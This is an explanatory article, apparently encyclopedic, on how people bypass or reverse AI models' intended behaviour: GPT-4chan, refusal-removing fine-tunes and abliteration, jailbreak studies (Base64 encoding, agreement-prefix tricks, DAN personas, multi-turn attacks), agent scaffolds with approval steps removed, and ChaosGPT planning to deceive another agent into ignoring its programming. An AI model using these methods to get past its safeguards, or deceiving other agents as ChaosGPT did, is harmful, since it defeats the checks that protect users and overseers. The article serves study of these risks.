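# Community-built variants of generative AI models: how users bypass or reverse intended behaviour, and what follows

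## What is a community-built variant?

A community-built variant is a version of a generative AI model, or of a program that runs on one, that someone other than the developer has made and shared. Generative models produce text, as ChatGPT does, or pictures from a written description, as Stable Diffusion does. A model's output depends on its weights, which are learned numbers; larger models have many billions of them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through a website or a paid connection. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download, run and change. People build on both kinds, but they can share the changed model itself only if it is open-weight.

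People mainly share these variants on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models much as GitHub hosts code. In its own review of the field, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models and noted that users increasingly make new models out of existing ones. Most of that work has nothing to do with safety, but some users set out to undo what a developer intended, or to build something that few developers would release. Most of the later arguments about such models had already come up in one case from 2022.

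### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube following, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had taken GPT-J, an open-weight text model, and trained it further on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and the resulting model wrote like the board's users. Racist, antisemitic and misogynist views are common on /pol/, according to The Gradient. The posts came from an already public data set of 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

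Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, and this frequency eventually exposed them as bots. Vee (2022) reports in *Automated Trolling* that Kilcher then made a few adjustments and sent them back in. He also put the trained model on Hugging Face, with code for running it but not the code for the bots. In the model's documentation, he strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

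Hugging Face first removed the demo from the model's page, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported. It then restricted access with a feature its staff had rushed out for the purpose, and finally disabled downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* quotes the company's chief executive saying it would probably have discouraged the project "if the author would have asked us". But a Hugging Face employee wrote that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release. Both accounts can be true if he asked how to publish the model but not whether to run the experiment.

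Kilcher challenged his critics to name one concrete harm from GPT-4chan, or a likely one that older models such as GPT-2 or GPT-J could not equally have caused. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that no ethics board for research on human subjects would have approved the experiment. The Gradient answered the challenge directly, arguing that a model that already produces hate speech saves a would-be spammer the work of training one, even if he still has to write the bot.

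The dispute is about marginal uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond other available means. Kilcher was right to use GPT-J as the baseline. His demand for documented harm was weaker because he made it within days of the release.

He also advertised the model as more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. The Gradient pointed out that all the models in question scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a slightly better score may only mean that the extra training had disrupted some of the original model's misconceptions.

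### How a model gets its intended behaviour

Training starts with pretraining. Developers show a text model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. For most image generators, developers add noise to captioned pictures and train the network to remove it. The finished network can then produce a new picture from pure noise and a caption. A pretrained text model, such as GPT-J, does little except continue text. If someone types in a question, it may add more questions instead of answering.

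Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests and good answers, and usually on preferences as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the assistant's weights are adjusted to favour answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights directly from the compared pairs, without a second model. A text model acquires refusal, the trained response of declining a request, mainly at this stage. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question about explosives, for example, but does not reliably remove the chemistry knowledge it gained in pretraining.

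Whoever deploys the model then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. It might tell the model to answer only questions about the company's products, keep a polite tone, and avoid giving legal advice. Many services also run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's input, the model's output, or both. Image generators depend heavily on filters and on the choice of training pictures, because most of them are not trained to refuse requests as chatbots are. The term "safeguard" covers all of these measures, whether they are part of the model's weights or added separately.

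### Where outsiders step in

Outsiders can change a model's behaviour through its instructions, through the program around it, or through its weights.

Anyone who can type can give a model custom instructions, and most of these are harmless, such as a persona or a house style. A jailbreak is an input that leaves the model's weights unchanged but gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent, for example by presenting the request as role play.

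A scaffold is a program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. It passes the model a goal, carries out the action the model's reply calls for, feeds back the result and repeats. Much scaffold code is public, so a person can change the goal or remove a step that requires human approval without knowing how models work internally. Filters are also part of the program around the model. Users cannot change the filters on a developer's own service, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer decides whether to use a filter.

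Changing the weights takes more skill, though much less than training a model from scratch. It produces a new file, and everyone who uses that file gets the changed behaviour.

| What people change | Access needed | Does the change last? | Can the model's developer see or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Any way of sending text to the model | For one conversation, or as long as the text stays in the system prompt | Yes on its own service, where it can log and patch; no on a downloaded copy |
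| Surrounding program | The program's code, plus a closed or open-weight model to connect it to | As long as someone runs the changed program | It can see requests to a closed model and block the account; it cannot recall the code |
| Weights | The weight files, or a fine-tuning service | Yes, in every copy | No, once people have downloaded the files; yes on its own fine-tuning service |

Fine-tuning services complicate the last row. Some developers of closed models let customers pay to train a private version, which changes the model's behaviour while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers do not have this control over downloaded weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of language models with loosened safeguards, argues that jailbreaks differ from changed weights because a provider can patch a jailbreak, whereas an altered model works without restrictions by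 design and anyone can redistribute it. Removing GPT-4chan from its original page, for example, did not affect existing copies. This problem has led to interest in tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate attempts to change the weights.

### How people change the weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. GPT-4chan, for example, is a fine-tune of GPT-J. The method is the same whether the examples are medical notes, Finnish poetry or forum abuse.

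An adapter is a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices and only they are trained. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while an adapter 16 columns wide needs about 131,000. Adapters therefore need less memory to train and are quick to share. QLoRA, which *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) discusses, saves more memory by training adapters on top of a frozen model in 4-bit form.

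A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It needs no further training, but the models normally have to share an architecture. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) distinguishes variants by their number of parent models, which is one for a fine-tuned model and several for a merged one.

Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision so the model fits on ordinary hardware. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The model may lose some accuracy, but quantisation is not intended to change its behaviour.

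Another method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that produces refusal. People mostly use "altered model" to mean a model whose weights someone has changed by any of these methods to weaken its safeguards.

### Bypassing, inverting, and doing neither

A variant bypasses a behaviour when it no longer shows that behaviour. For example, it answers a request that the original model declined, but otherwise works much as before. A variant inverts a behaviour when it actively does what the developer trained the model to avoid, or refuses what the developer trained it to do.

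The simplest way to tell a model that has merely lost its refusals from an inverted one is to ask for something harmless. Given a request for help with a job application, the first writes the letter, while the inverted model might insult the applicant, add a damaging sentence or decline to help. Researchers mostly report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but this does not separate the two because either can score high. Inversion does not require new weights. ChaosGPT, an agent program from 2023, got its destructive goals through instructions alone.

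GPT-4chan fits neither description neatly. GPT-J had no refusals to bypass, and its developers had not trained it to avoid abuse, so strictly there was nothing to invert. In effect, GPT-4chan is closer to inversion, because it produced hostile text without anyone asking for it.

Most variants neither bypass nor reverse a model's intended behaviour. They add a skill or a drawing style, or make the file smaller. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, thirteen are quantised (smaller) copies and five are fine-tunes. The model with the most children on the site is an image generator. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes how users built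 up libraries of artistic styles after the release of Stable Diffusion, and how a layer of intermediaries has since grown up between developers and users. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, quantised ones accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before, and merges for only 1.3%. The 8,608 repositories that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found by searching for words such as "uncensored" are a small fraction of all variants, even allowing for altered models without such labels.

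Some variants add a language, but Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually list fewer languages than their parents, and that the lists move towards English. People write these lists themselves, and a model may still handle languages that aren't listed.

Nobody has an exact count of variants, even for a single model family. For Qwen, the open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 the same month, according to Fortune (2026). Growth between March and August explains part of the difference, and the rest must come from different definitions of a derivative.

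The labels are unreliable in other ways too. Laufer and colleagues examined some 320,000 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in about 15% of cases, usually with looser terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for instance, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on. When a child of Gemma changes licence, it most often adopts one of two standard software licences that contain no such restriction, which may breach the original terms. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name their parent, so many variants do not appear in the family trees at all.

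## How far can instructions alone change a model's behaviour?

A few paragraphs of instructions can override behaviour that a developer built into a model through extensive training, for as long as the instructions remain in the model's context.

### Why instructions can defeat training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, which researchers still cite. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. One reply can usually do all three, but a jailbreak creates a case where no reply can.

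For example, a user might ask the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal is then unlikely, because in the model's training text, people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence. When Wei and colleagues swapped the phrase for a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. They also tried banning the words that refusals normally contain. When they reversed those rules to encourage apologies, the attack failed on every request in the set. These controls suggest that the attacks depended on the particular instructions, and not just on the length or strangeness of the prompt.

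The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns ciphers, computer encodings and many languages, but most of its examples of refusal may be in ordinary prose. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read them and answer without the usual refusal.

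The main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. A second set had 317 GPT-4-generated requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer directly. Attacks built on the two causes succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, and nobody scored its accuracy or usefulness.

Broader safety training can narrow the coverage gap. Competing objectives are harder to fix, because an assistant has to follow instructions to be useful. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not help, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode a cipher will not stop a request written in it.

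Neither cause is firmly established. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for these failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the coverage gap from tests that combine techniques a model withstands individually.

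### Personas and the people who share them

The best-known jailbreak of ChatGPT's first year was a persona called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user tells the model to answer as a character who is free of the assistant's rules. Wei and colleagues saw competing objectives here too, because the prompt contains dense instructions for playing the role and asks for replies that start with the character's name.

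People posted these personas on forums and revised them as OpenAI changed its models. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public data sets. The people who shared the prompts had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

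The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. A core of 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 "communities", meaning clusters of related prompts, not groups of people. Most new jailbreaks at first appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September 2023 most appeared on prompt-sharing websites. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt.

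Shen and colleagues then tried the jailbreak prompts on six models, using 107,250 test samples that covered 13 kinds of use forbidden by OpenAI's policy. Five prompts reached a 95% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. These figures measure breaches of policy more than danger, since the success rate was highest for political lobbying, followed by legal opinions and pornography. One open model, Dolly, answered about 86% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

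After OpenAI's update of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the patch's effect depended heavily on a prompt's wording. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing 10% of their words brought that back up to 86%.

### How often jailbreaks work now

Developers have long since replaced the models in those tests, and how far instructions alone can change a model's behaviour now depends heavily on the model and the user's persistence. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests by the network equipment company Cisco on 15 closed models from five developers. Cisco sent about 30,000 single prompts, then nearly 7,000 attacks spread over conversations in which the attacker could rephrase, build up context or escalate after a refusal.

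In these conversations, success rates ran from about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on roughly halved Grok's rate. Compared with single prompts, the rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon's models, however, resisted better in conversation than on single prompts. Role play and personas were still among the five kinds of strategy behind most of the results.

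In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran a more demanding test by looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance.

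| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Some of the successful attacks used building blocks that a person could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The zeros are not certifications, because FAR.AI held some attacks back and its dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker using its own tools.

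Skilled people have done better than automated search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. The institute's staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the work is getting harder. For requests about biological misuse, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. A persona copied from a forum is therefore unlikely to make the best-defended services answer a whole category of dangerous requests, but an expert might manage it given a day.

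### Personas defined as the opposite of the assistant

DAN's rules mostly remove restrictions. Some users go further and write personas with traits the developer trained the model to avoid, such as hostility or deceit. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it tends to play these characters as it would any other, within whatever limits its safeguards still impose.

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi.

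Nardo gives three versions of the reasoning. First, rules tend to appear in text alongside people breaking them, so a rule makes a violation more likely to follow. Second, fiction pairs heroes with villains who have the reverse traits, and a model trained on fiction has learned the pattern. Third, if a character is a list of traits, each with a sign, such as polite (+) and deceitful (−), nearly all of its description goes into specifying the traits, and flipping the signs adds very little. If K(x) is the length of the shortest full description of x, then K(opposite | assistant), the extra description needed once the assistant is given, is much smaller than K(opposite).

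The post also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the chatbot acting as the opposite character. In this account, a chatbot's output mixes a sincerely polite character with one that only pretends to be polite. A single rude reply rules out the sincere character for good, but a polite reply is consistent with both, so only the sincere character can be eliminated.

That argument is overstated. If the pretender slips in one reply out of twenty, each polite reply is weak evidence against it, and fifty in a row multiply its odds by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. On these assumptions, the chance that the pretender ever slips cannot exceed the probability it had at the start, however long the conversation runs.

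The post's evidence is also thin. Its main example is a collection of conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and stayed that way. People had gathered those conversations because they went wrong, and a model can continue a rude transcript in the same tone without having a hidden character. Nardo also cites experiments in which models expressed, for instance, a preference not to be shut down, but those experiments did not measure whether the opposite of a trained trait becomes easier to bring out.

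A reply on the same forum, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, suggests that the claim does not apply when a trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already common in the training data. Training for such a trait should not make the opposite easier to produce. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page counts DAN and most other chatbot jailbreaks as examples, but competing objectives can explain DAN without the hypothesis. A fairer test would compare how much instruction it takes to produce the opposite behaviour before and after training. Reversal through further training is a separate matter because it changes the model's weights.

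### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It published the results on 18 November. MeriTalk reports that investigators chose the services using survey and web traffic data. They asked two, selected at random, for plans for an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for plans for an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

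All four services refused requests at first. The investigators then used the techniques already described: role play, encoded requests, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and series of small, innocent-looking steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists these techniques and identifies the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Each service gave usable information in under 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which service produced which plan.

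GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites, though it changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions errors in the output, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the intended event. The investigators also supplemented the chatbots' output with outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans.

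Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between services, and GAO agreed. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had no baseline without a model, so it could not measure uplift. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

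The tests therefore show that determined investigators could get past the safeguards of four consumer services. They don't measure how often the safeguards fail, rank the services, or estimate how much the chatbots added to an ordinary web search. The results also don't conflict with FAR.AI's zeros for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI tested newer versions and looked for attacks that work across most of a domain, whereas GAO needed only one plan from each service and had people working on it for hours.

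### What limits this on a closed service

Each attempt on a closed model goes through an account that the company can monitor. In an earlier GAO review, developers said they may monitor for improper use, and one said it bars people who violate its policies. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that its moderation varies with an account's risk profile, and that the paid US accounts in the tests had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones.

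Monitoring often comes too late. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Shen and colleagues tested three filters in 2023, and the best cut jailbreak success by only nine percentage points. FAR.AI attributes the much stronger results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming "any single protection can be defeated".

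A company can also patch its model or replace it. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 responses from the GAO tests and ran them again on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said that the new model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives, though GAO did not verify this. Developers have to decide which weaknesses to fix first, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

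In the extreme case, the company can switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order was unwarranted but complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

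When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, accounts, monitoring and patches no longer apply, and filters are optional. The user also writes the system prompt and can edit earlier messages, two things Wei and colleagues did not allow their attackers to do. The user can also retry a request any number of times without anyone noticing.

The weights still contain whatever refusal training they had when the model was downloaded, but that training may not hold for long. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. A person who has the weights can also remove the refusals permanently, and then needs no jailbreak.

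## What do people gain by remixing public agent code?

Besides using instructions to change what a model writes, users can change its scaffold, the surrounding code that determines what happens to that writing. A different scaffold can turn the same model's replies into web searches, saved files, messages and running code. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a bare language model, which takes in one piece of text and returns another, is badly suited to tasks that have many parts or require trial and error or memory.

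### The agent loop

Auto-GPT made scaffolds popular. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, and in April it was the top trending project on GitHub. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program then ran a loop:

1. It sent the model the role, the goals, a list of available tools and a record of what had happened so far.
2. The model replied with a plan and named the next tool to use, such as a web search.
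3. The program ran the tool, normally after the user approved it.
4. It stored the result in a file or in its memory.
5. It sent the updated record back to the model, which revised the plan.

An agent comparing headphones might run a search in the first turn, visit a review site in the second and write a file of notes in the third. The model's only information about earlier turns is what the program sends it. Early agents often got stuck because, once this record grew too long for the model to take in, the model would generate a subtask that the agent had already done.

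A stranger can change the goal, remove the approval step, add tools or swap the model. A tool is ordinary code with a description for the model to read, so adding one may take only a few lines, and swapping the model usually means changing a setting. Auto-GPT's licence let anyone modify and republish it, and its makers advertised that it would pursue "whatever goal you set", as IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* reported.

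Most people give their agents ordinary goals. One version, ChefGPT, searched the internet for recipes and saved them. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum named after a less ordinary project, one user described adapting BabyAGI, a similar program, so that it could run indefinitely.

### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023 an anonymous YouTuber published a video of Auto-GPT running under the name ChaosGPT. Its assigned role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality.

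The YouTuber also turned on "continuous mode", in which the program runs without asking for approval. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) noted that Auto-GPT displayed a warning that this mode was "potentially dangerous". The original program offered all of these settings. The Decoder called ChaosGPT a modified version of Auto-GPT, but the forum user's description of it as "basically just an instance of AutoGPT" seems more accurate.

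Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* gives the fullest account of the run. The agent first planned to find the most destructive weapon available. A Google search led it to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and it proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers. It later started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The second agent declined, replying that it was focused on peace. The first agent then planned to deceive the second and tell it to ignore its programming. When that failed, the first agent went back to searching Google.

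By the time Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. In one of them, it wrote that humans must be eliminated.

It got no further because it had a grand goal but could only search the web, handle files, run code, start other agents and tweet. Nothing in its plans turned those abilities into power over anything. Other agents of the time were also weak. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 study that tested four agent designs on skills a program would need to copy itself and survive independently. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

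ChaosGPT showed that a destructive goal in the settings did not by itself stop the model from planning. The Decoder reported that the main agent also ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model both acted as the destructive agent and refused to help that agent, depending on the text it received. One likely reason is that the main agent's individual steps, such as a search or a tweet, looked harmless.

The run is poor evidence about AI systems' own goals, since a person wrote the ones ChaosGPT was given. Vice contrasted it with the older worry that an AI might cause a catastrophe as a by-product of some innocent task, and the run did not test that. The only evidence is a video from the program's anonymous operator, and the forum user wondered whether ChaosGPT was still running.

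### How much a scaffold adds to the same model

Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to compare improvements that people make to a model after its main training. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores p on a test, and scores p* with a scaffold. They estimate C′, the amount of training computing the model would need to reach p* without the scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the scaffold raised the score as much as five times the training computing would have.

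Davidson and colleagues' main example for agents is LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible solutions, tests them and uses the failures to guide the next attempt. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, so they judged the gain from LATS to be equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. LATS needed no extra training, but it made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

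That figure comes from one scaffold on one test, and the researchers combined other people's results instead of running their own experiments. On a question-answering test they got a gain of about 400, but it was based on only two data points and they called it very uncertain. The measure also cannot be calculated where scaffolds matter most, which is on tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, however much extra training it gets.

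Results from 2026 show how much the scaffold, which testers usually call a harness, can still matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. Its score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages in long histories. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

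OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which makes the test, found a similar effect in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning data between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
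|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The adapter's best score was 99.9% and the standard harness's was 62.7%. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the adapter scored higher and cost less at every setting. Part of its advantage comes from keeping information that the standard harness discards, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a scaffold adds to a model without one.

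The Provider Adapter was not a community product either. It relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models. But any developer can call those features, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so a hobbyist's agent could use them too.

Outsiders have also built harnesses. TNW reports that with a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes an open-source contest won by the company Tufa Labs, whose entry gives a small open model a live Python session and treats each game as a coding problem.

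A better model can matter more than a better scaffold. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Someone with a working agent may be able to get much of that improvement by switching the model it calls.

### Public agent code in attacks

The best-documented example is HexStrike-AI, a public framework that connects language models to more than 150 security tools. Security teams can use it to find weaknesses in systems they have permission to test. In September 2025, the security company Check Point warned that criminals had started using it within hours of its release to target newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a line of network equipment.

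The evidence that attackers used HexStrike-AI to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities was mostly forum talk. Headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* and SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* nevertheless presented the abuse as established. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". Check Point's *Partner POV Hexstrike-AI When LLMs Meet Zero-Day Exploitation* mentions attempted attacks, but takes them from the same forum talk. The claim that the framework cut the work from days to under ten minutes also came from the people posting.

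Google has better evidence, because it can see how people use its Gemini models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT31, a hacking group based in China, trying out HexStrike with Gemini. The group posed as a security researcher and had the model analyse test results for specific US targets. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

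The same edition covers Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot service whose sellers advertised a custom, self-hosted AI. Google found that the service ran on commercial models, including Gemini, connected through HexStrike and three other open-source products. Google also noted an agent tool called AutoGPT, but had seen no evidence of anyone using its advertised abilities in real attacks.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used HexStrike and Strix, another public security framework, against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike worked with a separate memory program that kept track of what the agent had found out about the target, so the agent could choose its next tool with little supervision. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. These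 steps come before a break-in, and Google's account is not evidence that either target was breached.

Other groups were still experimenting. Google saw some trying OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which suggests they were rehearsing. Others tried a public add-on for Anthropic's coding agent that supplies details of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities.

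In these cases the attackers gained more from saved labour than from new behaviour. They didn't have to connect a model to existing tools themselves, because the public code already did so, and the agent could do repetitive work that a person would otherwise do by hand. As of February, Google had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI.

### What limits these agents

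A scaffold can only work with the ability the model has. It can give a weak model several attempts, but someone or something still has to recognise the right answer. Models have become much more capable since ChaosGPT, so that run is weak evidence of what the same goals would produce with a current model. Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protections before a model seems dangerous, to allow for improvements that outsiders may add later.

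Running costs are another limit, because each turn of the loop is a separate paid request. At GPT-4's lowest launch prices, a turn that sent 6,000 tokens and got 500 back cost about 21 cents, so a hundred turns cost $21, even if most of them repeated earlier work. That would put off some hobbyists, but hardly a state-backed group. It is also far less than the cost of training a frontier model, which Davidson and colleagues put at around $50 million for GPT-4. Google found that some attackers avoid paying by stealing access keys from badly secured AI tools, and that they also resell the keys, whose owners are charged for the use.

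Providers of closed models can also cut off an agent's access, as Google did with APT31 and Xanthorox. But Google's May edition describes attackers who automatically register accounts and rotate through them, partly to exploit free trials. Running the agent on a downloaded open-weight model avoids the risk of being cut off, but the operator then needs suitable hardware and is limited to what that model can do.

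## How does further training undo or reverse safety training?

People can undo a model's refusal training by training it further, with far less data and money than the developer needed. Further training can also undo it by accident, and some narrow kinds of training make a helpful assistant hostile.

### What fine-tuning changes

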